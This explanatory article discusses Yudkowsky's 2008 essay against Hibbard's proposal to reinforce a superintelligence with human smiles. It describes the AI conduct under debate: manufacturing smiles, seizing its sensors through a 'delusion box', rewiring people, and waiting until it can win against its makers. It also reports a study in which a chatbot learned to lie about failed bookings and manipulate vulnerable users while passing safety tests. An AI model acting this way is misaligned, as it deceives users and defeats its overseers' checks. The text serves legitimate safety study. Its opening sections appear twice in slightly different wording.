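# Yudkowsky's "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" and the case against simple goals such as smiles

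## Hibbard's proposal and the reasoning Yudkowsky saw behind it

"Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 August 2008. It discusses a plan to build a very capable AI and let human happiness, as shown in people's smiles, shape what the AI does. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would seem to work while it was weak but would go disastrously wrong once it became a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at reaching goals across all domains. The term "Friendliness" follows his 2001 treatise *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, where he used the capitalized word for benevolent AI. A Friendly AI in this sense is one whose effects on the world are good by human standards, however capable it becomes.

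When the dispute behind the essay began, Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many readers now know him as co-author, with Nate Soares, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blog post *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) describes the two as apparently almost certain that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity.

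Yudkowsky's main target was Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who wrote about computer visualization before he wrote about AI. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a running list of his work, Hibbard gives a 2001 article as his first publication on intelligent machines and says it defines his basic position. According to the same list, he became a research associate of Yudkowsky's institute in December 2012. Both men thought superintelligence was dangerous, but they disagreed about what would make it safe.

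### The 2001 proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and much more intelligent ones soon after. They would run on internet servers and talk with billions of people at once. The best-known scheme for keeping such machines safe was Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, from 1942, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Hibbard thought laws were the wrong tool because they are always ambiguous and applying them takes judgement. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He compared laws to expert systems, AI programs that run on fixed rules, and said that neither approach works.

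Hibbard sharpened this into a dilemma in a follow-up paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*. He wrote that somebody has to judge the hard cases, but there is no safeguard if the machines judge their own, and the complexity of the problems such machines face will overwhelm human judges.

Hibbard based his alternative on how animals learn. Learning requires values that mark some outcomes as good and others as bad, and in people the emotions provide these values. The counterpart in AI is reinforcement learning, training in which behaviour followed by a reward signal becomes more likely. Hibbard therefore proposed that designers choose the emotions that drive an AI's behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour, and he chose unconditional love for all humans.

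In Hibbard's proposal, engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire the result of that learning into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces what the machine has been doing and unhappiness discourages it. The complex machines also learn to predict future human happiness, much as investors' learning programs predict the prices of securities, and these predictions serve as values too. Finally, the machines learn to predict measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth, which Hibbard would also use as values.

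Hibbard warned that designers must not reduce a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because that could reward behaviour that causes the deaths of unhappy people. If three people have happiness levels of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6; if the third person dies, the average rises to 8.5. His model was a mother's love for her children, who values each one and puts her energy where it is needed. He repeated the point in the follow-up paper and gave it its own line in *What is This Thing Called Love?*, his one-slide summary of the scheme. He also wanted machines to have no values in their own interest. Even a machine's wish for human company should count only when people want its company.

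The description in Yudkowsky's essay, "reinforced by human smiles", is therefore narrower than what Hibbard wrote. A smile is one expression in one of three channels, and the short version leaves out the forecasts, health and wealth, and the warning. Omitting the other channels probably matters less than omitting the rest, since a machine able to manufacture smiles could presumably manufacture cheerful voices too. But a machine that also values health has at least one reason to avoid some of the outcomes Yudkowsky describes, and the warning shows that Hibbard had already seen one way a happiness target can kill people. However, the column gives no rule for turning its analogy of a mother's love into a reward, and by 2006 Hibbard was himself writing about how to combine many people's happiness into one reinforcement value.

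### From the column to the essay

*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique, dates the start of the debate between Hibbard and Yudkowsky to 2006, but they were already debating in 2003.

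## Hibbard's proposal and the reasoning Yudkowsky saw behind it

"Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" is an essay on artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 August 2008. It concerns a plan to build a very capable AI and let human happiness, as shown in people's smiles, shape what the AI does. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would seem to work while it was weak but would go disastrously wrong once it became a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at reaching goals across all domains. In his 2001 treatise *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky used the capitalized word "Friendliness" for benevolent AI. A Friendly AI in this sense has good effects on the world by human standards, however capable it becomes.

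When the dispute behind the essay began, Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many readers now know him as co-author, with Nate Soares, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blog post *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) describes the two as apparently almost certain that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity.

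Yudkowsky's main target was Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who wrote about computer visualization before he wrote about AI. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's running list of his work, gives a 2001 article as his first publication on intelligent machines and the statement of his basic position. It also lists him as becoming a research associate of Yudkowsky's institute in December 2012. Both men thought superintelligence was dangerous, but they disagreed about what would make it safe.

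### The 2001 proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and much more intelligent ones soon after. They would run on internet servers and talk with billions of people at once. The best-known scheme for keeping such machines safe was a fictional one, Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics from 1942, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Hibbard thought laws were the wrong tool because they are always ambiguous and applying them takes judgement. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He compared laws to expert systems, AI programs that run on fixed rules, and said that neither approach works.

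Hibbard developed this into a dilemma in a follow-up paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*. He wrote that somebody has to judge the hard cases, but that there is no safeguard if the machines judge their own, and that the complexity of the problems will overwhelm humans if they judge instead.

Hibbard's alternative started from how animals learn. Learning requires values that mark some outcomes as good and others as bad, and in people the emotions provide these values. The counterpart in AI is reinforcement learning, training in which behaviour followed by a reward signal becomes more likely. Hibbard therefore argued that designers should choose the emotions from which behaviour grows instead of forbidding bad behaviour, and he chose unconditional love for all humans.

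In Hibbard's proposal, engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire the result of that learning into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces the machine's behavior and human unhappiness discourages it. The complex machines also learn to predict future human happiness, much as investors' learning programs predict the prices of securities, and these predictions serve as values too. Finally, the machines learn to predict measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth, and Hibbard would use those as values as well.

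Hibbard warned that designers must not reduce a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because that could reward behaviour that causes the deaths of unhappy people. For example, if three people have happiness levels of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, but it rises to 8.5 if the third person dies. His model was instead a mother's love for her children, in which she values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He repeated the point in the follow-up paper and in *What is This Thing Called Love?*, a one-slide summary of the scheme. He also wanted machines to have no values in their own interest. Under his proposal, even a machine's wish for human company should count only when people want the company.

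Yudkowsky's description, "reinforced by human smiles", is therefore narrower than what Hibbard wrote. A smile is one expression in one of three channels, and the description also leaves out the forecasts, health and wealth, and the warning. Omitting the other channels probably matters little, since a machine able to manufacture smiles could presumably manufacture cheerful voices too. The other omissions matter more, because a machine that also values health has at least one reason to avoid some of the outcomes Yudkowsky describes, and the warning shows that Hibbard had already seen one way in which a happiness target can kill people. However, the column offers a mother's love only as an analogy, with no rule for turning it into a reward, and by 2006 Hibbard was himself writing about how to combine many people's happiness into one overall reinforcement value.

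### From the column to the essay

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were already debating in 2003, although *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique, dates their debate from 2006. In May 2003, Hibbard criticized the Singularity Institute for neglecting politics. He argued that companies and governments would build the most powerful AIs, and that only regulation could make them build safe ones. Yudkowsky (2003) replied by email that the real danger was people destroying the world by accident, through an AI that did not behave as they expected. He then challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help.

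Hibbard (2003) answered on 29 May with a one-sentence regulation requiring any artifact that learns and can perform more than some number of operations a second (he guessed 10^15) to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Software trained by experts in human behaviour would recognize that happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected the same day, in a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply, that quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this value. This was the core of the smile argument, five years before "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness", and Yudkowsky applied it to voices and body language as well as faces. Hibbard too had begun to shorten the proposal, as his regulation left out health and wealth and the warning about averages.

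In June 2006 Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists his draft chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Two draft papers*). One of them, published as Yudkowsky (2008), used Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure, in which an AI faithfully runs its program but does not do what its designers expected. Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006) objected the next day, and the two argued by email until the middle of the month. During the exchange Hibbard (2006) withdrew the hard-wiring step but kept happiness as the basic value.

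Yudkowsky (2006) explained on 6 June that he quoted Hibbard, though others had made similar suggestions, because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people. Most of the others had spoken in conversation or on email lists, where he thought it unfair to hold them to the standards of print, so he looked for a journal citation. He described the source as a peer-reviewed AI journal, but the piece appeared in *Computer Graphics*, and Hibbard begins it by calling it a column and a summary of a book draft. This doesn't affect whether the criticism is sound, but it explains why the piece has no algorithm or mathematics and so offers little to test.

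Yudkowsky returned to the case at length in *Magical Categories* on 24 August 2008 and published a sequel, "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness", six days later. Each text included less of Hibbard's proposal than the one before. The draft chapter quoted it through the forecasts of happiness, *Magical Categories* ended the quotation just before them, and "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" kept only the smiles.

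### Qualitative reasoning

Yudkowsky opens that second essay by asking what someone who proposes such a machine could be thinking. His answer is qualitative reasoning, which means reasoning about the direction of changes and about thresholds, without exact quantities. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers study it as a small field.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pot of water on a stove. Turning up the burner heats the water faster. At a fixed temperature the water starts to boil away, faster if the flame is higher, until the pot is dry. People can work this out without a thermometer or a timer. A cook who knows only which way each quantity changes still knows to turn the burner up to boil the water and to keep an eye on the pot. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of reasoning is a large part of human common sense, and that it works as well as it does because people watch what happens and change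 the plan when something unexpected turns up.

The method has a known limit. Suppose the cook turns up the burner and also opens a tap over the pot. Boiling lowers the amount of water and the tap raises it. If the tap adds 3 grams a second while 1 gram boils away, the pot fills; if 5 grams boil away, it empties. Both cases have one plus and one minus, so the signs alone can't show whether the water level rises or falls without the sizes of the two effects.

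Yudkowsky attributes the following reasoning to Hibbard. The happier people are, the more they smile. Smiles reinforce the AI's behaviour, so the AI does more of whatever makes people happy. Happiness is good, so the AI will make the world better, and someone should switch it on.

Every link in this chain carries a plus sign. The conclusion looks inevitable only because the chain leaves out everything that might carry a minus, so the ambiguity of the tap and the burner never comes up. Hibbard's own warning supplies an example. A reward for average happiness can raise both the happiness of the survivors and the number of deaths, and the signs alone are not enough to determine whether the world has improved.

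The essay's first objection comes from a second weakness. The opening link in the reasoning is that happiness leads to smiles, but the AI is rewarded for the smiles. The plan works only if more smiles also mean more happiness, and the opening link does not establish that. Smiles could have other causes, just as water can be boiled with a vacuum pump instead of heat.

Yudkowsky presents the chain as a guess about Hibbard's thinking, and Hibbard's published reasons look rather different. He argued from the failure of laws and from a theory of how brains learn. In the follow-up paper he added the political reason that democracy trusts people to judge their own interests, so a machine should be guided by whether people are happy. A person reasoning only by plus signs would have missed some of what he wrote, especially the warning. Still, his proposal does rely on the link from happy people to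 a good machine, and whether the objections to that link succeed doesn't depend on what he was thinking in 2001.

### Rewards and utility functions

Partway through the essay Yudkowsky repairs the design on the proposer's behalf. The repair depends on a distinction between two kinds of agent.

The first kind of agent gets its reward through its sensors. If o₁, o₂ and so on are the sensor readings at each moment, and r is the rule that turns a reading into a reward, the agent favours whatever behaviour gives the highest expected total of r(o₁) + r(o₂) + …. The state of the world matters only through what reaches the sensors. Yudkowsky reads Hibbard's design this way.

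The second kind of agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. It uses its sensors to build a model of the world, but places no value on the sensor readings themselves. For each plan *a*, it considers the possible outcomes *w*, and it picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of P(*w* given *a*) × U(*w*) over those outcomes. Here P is the probability of an outcome and U is its utility.

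In an invented example, an AI chooses between two plans. Plan A makes a thousand people happy, and they smile at the AI's camera. Plan B shows the camera a million stored pictures of smiles and helps nobody. An agent rewarded for each smile it sees scores A at 1,000 and B at 1,000,000, so it prefers B. An agent whose utility function counts happy people in its model of the world scores A at 1,000 and B at 0, so it prefers A. The repair is therefore to have the AI maximize happiness in the world and treat smiles only as evidence of it.

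Hibbard did not accept such a narrow meaning of reinforcement learning. In his last email of the exchange, Hibbard (2006) called it a way of stating a problem that many algorithms might solve, and counted biological evolution and the scientific method as instances. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) describes it simply as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means. By that definition, an agent with a utility function might qualify too. Yudkowsky (2006) had already complained that Hibbard would claim any missing ingredient as part of the framework.

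The forecasting step in the 2001 column makes the classification even harder. Hibbard wanted predictions of future happiness to serve as values. If the machine predicts what its hard-wired recognizer will report, it is an agent of the first kind with foresight, and it will predict that Plan B scores well. If it predicts how people will actually fare, it is close to the second kind. It is unclear from the column which he meant, though in 2012 he published a paper in favour of utility functions defined over a model of the environment.

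Yudkowsky finds three problems, conceding more to the proposer with each one. First, smiles have causes other than happiness, and a superintelligence would find or invent such causes where a weaker system could not. Second, an AI that aims at happiness in the world needs a definition of happiness, which may include things no human would call happy. Third, even an AI with exactly the human concept of happiness would give up anything else people value, including the truth, whenever this produced more happiness.

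## Problem one: there are other ways to cause smiles

Happiness is the typical cause of a smile and the first that most people think of, but Yudkowsky's first argument begins with the other causes. People also smile for photographs, for example, and at customers they dislike, and an AI rewarded for smiles would count those smiles too.

A capable planner looks for ways to reach its goal faster, more reliably or with fewer resources. Yudkowsky's example is food, which people once got only by hunting and gathering. Later they farmed, and hospitals now feed some patients through tubes, partly with synthetic vitamins. He expects a superintelligence to go much further with smiles, developing its own nanotechnology and manufacturing the least resource-intensive object that it counts as a smile.

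A weak AI can do none of this. It can cause smiles only by pleasing people, so it does that, and the plan looks like a success. As a made-up example, suppose the AI has 1,000 units of resources and pleasing one person takes 10, so it gets 100 smiles. Manufacturing a smile would take a hundredth of a unit, but the AI doesn't yet know how. Once it learns, the same 1,000 units produce 100,000 smiles, and the AI has no more reason to please anyone, even though its goal hasn't changed.

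Yudkowsky thinks many plans for Friendly AI share this weakness. They might appear to work while the AI is less capable than people, then fail once it is more capable and nobody can correct it.

### Whether testing would reveal the problem

Yudkowsky scorns the obvious reply that engineers will test the AI and fix whatever goes wrong, because the tests take place while the AI is weak and the failure comes later. In the example above, engineers could watch the AI cause a million genuine smiles and still not learn what it will do once it can manufacture smiles.

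Yudkowsky had already made this point to Hibbard in May 2003, when he wrote that the plan would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the physical ability to replace humans with mannequins, or calculated that it could not win the resulting fight. In the first case the AI behaves well because it has no alternative, whereas in the second it has one but is waiting because it expects to lose. The 2008 essay relies only on the lack of means, which leaves more room for testing than Yudkowsky allows. Engineers could put a weak AI in a simulation with a pretend smile factory and see whether it uses the factory. That test might expose an AI that lacks only the means, but it would not expose one that recognizes the test and waits.

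Hibbard answered the next day that an intelligent machine would not look for such shortcuts. He wrote that babies start with simple values about touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and that these grow into a rich set of values about the mother as the baby learns about the world. He added that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurs to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

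The example is good, but it supports Yudkowsky's argument more than Hibbard's. A man who valued only the sound wouldn't object to the tape. Hibbard objects because he cares about his wife and uses the sound to judge how she is. He later explained his own motives in the same way. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) wrote that he doesn't become a meth addict because his motives depend on his model of the world, which predicts that addiction would destroy his concern for his health and family. The 2003 reply doesn't explain why a machine that starts with a reward for smiles would come to care about the people smiling.

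Richard Loosemore, a critic of such scenarios, had a different reason to trust testing. According to Ben Goertzel's article for IEET, Loosemore argued that an AI that took its instructions so literally would be ignoring a huge amount of context about people's intentions, and would therefore have failed earlier tests. Loosemore goes further in the abstract of his own paper, where he calls the whole class of scenarios logically incoherent and predicts that such an AI would notice the contradiction and modify itself to be safe. The argument about tests is reasonable for an AI that misunderstands people, but the smile-seeker can know exactly what its designers meant. It can also pass every early test, because at that stage pleasing people is still its best source of smiles.

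Some readers of the essay doubted the sudden jump in capability. One commenter expected many AIs of varying ability, each with its own reasons to stop a rival from getting far ahead. The same commenter thought someone in 2025 with a less-than-human AI to help would be better able to solve these problems than people working without such help in 2008. Another commenter asked what a less capable AI could do to a superhuman one.

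The speed at which capability grows matters here. Many easier tricks, such as flattery and deception, fall between pleasing people and manufacturing smiles, and an AI that improves slowly should reach these while its makers can still switch it off. Slow growth therefore makes a warning likely, provided that people look for it and the AI has no reason to hide what it is doing. Yudkowsky's wording is consistent with this, since he says only that "quite a few" failures stay hidden until the AI is more capable than people.

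### Taking over the sensors

Yudkowsky thinks that Hibbard's actual design would fail more directly, with the AI seizing its own sensors and feeding itself pictures of smiles instead of causing smiles in the world. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, he had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI learns about its surroundings by weighing every computer program that could have produced its observations. No computer can carry out this calculation, so nobody can build AIXI, but theorists use it to study what a reward-seeker would do at the limit of intelligence.

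Ring and Orseau formalized the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using an agent modelled on AIXI. Every observation from the world passes through a device called a delusion box before it reaches the agent. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it at any step and so choose what it will observe. Rewards run from 0 to 1 and arrive as part of the observation, so the agent can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 for ever.

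The agent doesn't know at the outset that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *p*, because the reward is 1 if the box is there and no less than 0 if it isn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would earn a perfect 1 in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore certainly better once

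*p* > *pr* + 1 − *p*, which rearranges to *p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work earns 0.8 on average, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If it earns 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.67. An agent with a higher average reward needs more confidence before it switches, but as long as that average is below 1, a confident enough agent will still switch. The threshold is an upper limit, and the agent may well switch sooner, because the calculation overstates the value of honest work.

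Hibbard (2012) reports this argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* and adds that exploration can bring *p* as close to 1 as the agent needs. He also notes that such arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau write them formally but call their results "statements" and "arguments". Even so, the reasoning is simple and its assumptions are plain. It applies to an agent that cares only about the reward it observes and can learn to control what it observes.

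This failure doesn't require a reward signal. Ring and Orseau also studied an agent that tries to reach a goal and another that tries to predict its observations, and argued that both would use the box. The goal-seeking agent relies on its observations to judge whether it has reached its goal, so false observations satisfy it as well as true ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. So giving an AI a goal instead of a reward doesn't prevent the failure unless the goal concerns the world beyond its sensors.

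Yudkowsky adds that the AI would need as many resources as possible to keep the pictures coming. This claim needs further argument, because an agent that already receives the maximum reward might do nothing more. Ring and Orseau provide part of that argument by considering an agent whose code can be altered by its environment. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it receives the full reward for as long as its code stays intact.

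Survival might require very little, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that it might require a great deal. A simple agent may associate reward with doing what people ask, but a smarter one sees that it could have the maximum reward at every step forever. To secure its electricity and spare parts, and to stop people from interfering, it might try to control much of society and the economy. By contrast, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that an agent which hijacks its reward may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. That is a fair point about AIXI, which treats itself as outside the world, but it is little reassurance about a machine that knows where its own computer is.

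Not every reward-seeker has to seek power, either. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) accept that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power over its own reward, but they describe a variant of AIXI that learns not to seek such power. It eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, and relies on the mentor less and less. The variant shows that the incentive has exceptions, but like AIXI, it requires too much computation for anyone to run.

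### Hibbard's first repair

Hibbard answered the delusion box by defining utility on what the agent believes about the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first learns a model of its environment by choosing the program that best explains its history of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and their happiness is one of his motives. Watching a film of happy dogs would not change what he believes about his own, so he gains nothing by deluding himself.

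This is close to the repair Yudkowsky made on the proposer's behalf. Hibbard acknowledges the limits of his version, which he demonstrates with two simple examples but does not prove in general. The designers must also describe in advance what they care about, such as particular people and their health, in a form the agent can match to its learned model. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails.

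Hibbard adds another limit in a later paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. He explains that his agent keeps observing the world because chance events would otherwise leave it uncertain what state the world is in. In a world without chance, an agent that had learned the rules could predict everything and would not have this reason to keep observing. This limit matters little in practice, since no real agent will have a perfect model of a perfectly predictable world.

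### Altering the people

A utility function over the world stops the AI from fooling itself with pictures of smiles, but people are part of the world and the AI can change them. It could rewire a face to smile, or a brain to report satisfaction with anything. The AI's model and sensors would be accurate, but people would still have lost what the designers wanted for them.

Hibbard later accepted that his own proposal had this error. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concedes that an AI built on the later form of his idea, valuing people's "long-term life satisfaction", would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) concedes that the proposal in the 2001 column itself might lead AI agents to alter humans "to increase their expressions of happiness". In both works he credits Hutter, who had discussed in 2005 how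 an AI might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and Daniel Dewey, who argued in 2011 that reward-seeking agents would alter their environments whether or not this served human goals.

In the 2012 note, Hibbard still rejects the claim that his AI would tile the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, but says that his admission of the "true error" makes the argument moot. This understates Yudkowsky's case. The 2008 essay opens with tiny pictures of smiles, but it also describes human faces wired into permanent smiles and brains stimulated into permanent happiness. Both involve altering people to get a better score, which is the error Hibbard admits. He never conceded that the AI would count the tiny faces as smiles or as happiness, which is a separate issue.

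The best-known name for this kind of failure, perverse instantiation, comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means satisfying a stated goal in a way that goes against the intent behind it. In Bostrom's example, people ask an AI to make them smile. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes the AI acting on their facial muscles or brain chemistry rather than on the things that usually make them happy. If they ask to be made happy instead, Bostrom's AI puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Yudkowsky's essay also moves from faces to brains, but the similarity alone doesn't show that Bostrom took the example from him or from Hibbard. The underlying idea is much older, as the reading group notes, citing the stories of King Midas and of genies.

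### Letting present people judge the future

Hibbard's second repair, set out in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* and developed in his book, is to have the AI judge possible futures by the values people hold today rather than the values they would hold in those futures. Suppose the AI could rewire Ann's brain so that she gives everything the top mark of 1. If it uses the values she would have after the rewiring, that future scores 1 and beats a future in which she is merely healthy and free, to which she gives 0.9. If it uses her present values, the rewired future may score only 0.1, and the AI leaves her brain alone.

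In Hibbard's notation, the AI replaces *u_d(z′)(h_d(z′))* with *u_d(z_m)(h_d(z′))*. Here *h_d(z′)* is what person *d* experiences in the future *z′*, and *u_d* is how that person values it. The replacement takes *u_d* from the present, *z_m*, so the AI cannot raise the score by changing the person's values later. To compute the score, the AI has its model of each person as they are now explore a simulation of the future and rate it from 0 to 1. It then combines the ratings, giving extra weight to improvements for people whose ratings are low.

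The list of people also comes from the present, so the AI gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please. Hibbard has the AI count a dead person's rating as 0, because if it dropped the dead from its average, it could raise the score by letting dissatisfied people die.

This answers the problem of rewiring brains, but it leaves several difficulties. Human values change, and Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe for an AI to run the world by old ones, just as nobody today would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore has the AI relearn people's values at intervals, whether or not its current utility function favours doing so. But an AI that serves today's values has some reason to steer what people will value tomorrow. It would steer them towards today's values, whereas the original design would have made people easy to please. Hibbard (2019), in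 *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, leaves open how people today would value futures in which their values have changed.

The design also depends on an accurate model of every person, which requires extensive surveillance. It further depends on people's ability to judge a future they see only in simulation. Hibbard acknowledges that no computer in this universe could solve his equations exactly, so any real system would have to approximate them.

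Hibbard was nevertheless optimistic that an AI could learn human values. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) he argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn them. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, replied that capability does not imply motivation. Muehlhauser was right on this point, as Hibbard's own equations show. They have to specify whose values the AI uses, and from what time, because an AI that knew everybody's values perfectly could still choose to change them.

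### Training on human approval

Developers now train chatbots partly on human approval, which makes part of the argument testable. A thumbs-up from a user resembles a smile in that it usually follows from good help but can have other causes.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highly rated replies and away from the badly rated ones, then used the updated chatbot in the next round. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four types, in which users talked about personal problems as if in therapy, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful, or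 discussed politics.

The booking task comes closest to Yudkowsky's argument. When the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. With training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. It got the approval that normally follows a successful booking, even though the user had no ticket.

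The model had already gone through safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost every setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In the therapy setting, the chatbot came to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted it to.

In another version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background text described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when these vulnerable users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify them and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating the rest properly. A tester could easily miss this, because a random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of including no vulnerable users.

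The researchers' fixes only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

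A milder case occurred in a real product. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Both cases support Yudkowsky's claim that approval has causes other than the intended one and that optimization can find them. They also count against any strong version of his claim about timing, because a small model, far from superintelligent, learned its shortcuts within a few rounds of training, and OpenAI noticed the flattery soon enough to withdraw the update. The study's results on the vulnerable 2% and on the safety tests support a weaker version, in which the failure appears early but ordinary testing can miss it.

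The study still differs greatly from the 2008 scenario. Williams and colleagues simulated their users and describe the harmful-advice setting as unrealistic. Their training method strengthens whichever sampled replies earn good ratings, so the chatbot need not have planned to win approval or even represented approval as a goal. It also could not directly change its ratings or anyone's brain, and could influence users only through what it wrote in conversations of one or two turns.

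## Problem two: what the AI would count as happiness

Yudkowsky's second argument is that people designing an AI to promote happiness in the world would give it the wrong idea of happiness and not find out until it was too late. His example is the "Super Happy Agent", a tiny artificial agent that the AI would count as enormously happy. Most of the reasoning comes from *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky imagines such an agent with a happiness counter set to a googolplex, a number far too long to write out. An AI that accepted the counter as happiness could produce these agents with far fewer resources than it would need to produce happy people.

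Most people would reject the counter at once, but the AI would have learned about happiness from examples, none of which resembled it. Some ordinary cases are hard to judge too. Yudkowsky asks whether readers would have called the happiness of cocaine "happiness" if the question had come up in another context.

### Why examples don't settle a concept

A concept here is a rule that classifies every possible image as positive or negative. If images have four pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible images and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 concepts. Suppose a teacher labels 10 of the images. Each of the other 6 could still be positive or negative, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts fit all the labels. For any unlabelled image, 32 of those concepts classify it as positive and 32 as negative, so the learner can infer nothing about it from the labels alone.

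The numbers are far larger for realistic pictures. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The number of possible concepts is 2^(2^65,536).

To learn anything, then, a learner must prefer some concepts to others before it sees the labels. This preference is its inductive bias. Suppose one learner favours rules about single pixels and classifies an image as positive if its top-left pixel is black. Another favours rules about the number of black pixels and classifies an image as positive if at least three are black. These rules agree on 11 of the 16 images. If the teacher takes all 10 examples from those 11, both learners classify them all correctly but disagree about an image in which only the top-left pixel is black.

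Yudkowsky's smile example has the same structure. The AI's training data has three smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Later, as a superintelligence, it encounters another human smile, some galaxies and nanofactories, and two smiley faces made of molecules. The training data fits equally well with a concept that accepts only the human smile and with one that also accepts the molecular faces.

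He also tells a story about the US Army, in which researchers had 100 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of empty forest. They trained a neural network on half of each set and tested it on the rest, and it classified every photo correctly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the forest photos on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Holding back half the photos was good practice, but it couldn't reveal the mistake because those photos had the same flaw.

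Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and warns that it might not be true, so it isn't evidence of how often such mistakes happen. Even if the story is false, success on one set of cases doesn't guarantee success on cases that come from somewhere else.

An engineer might add molecular smileys to the training data with a negative label, which would deal with the smileys, but only because someone has thought of them. Yudkowsky argues that people can't list all the hard cases in advance, since they haven't yet decided what they think about many of them. He mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody labelling them would have needed to think about a person who still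 breathed after losing much of her brain.

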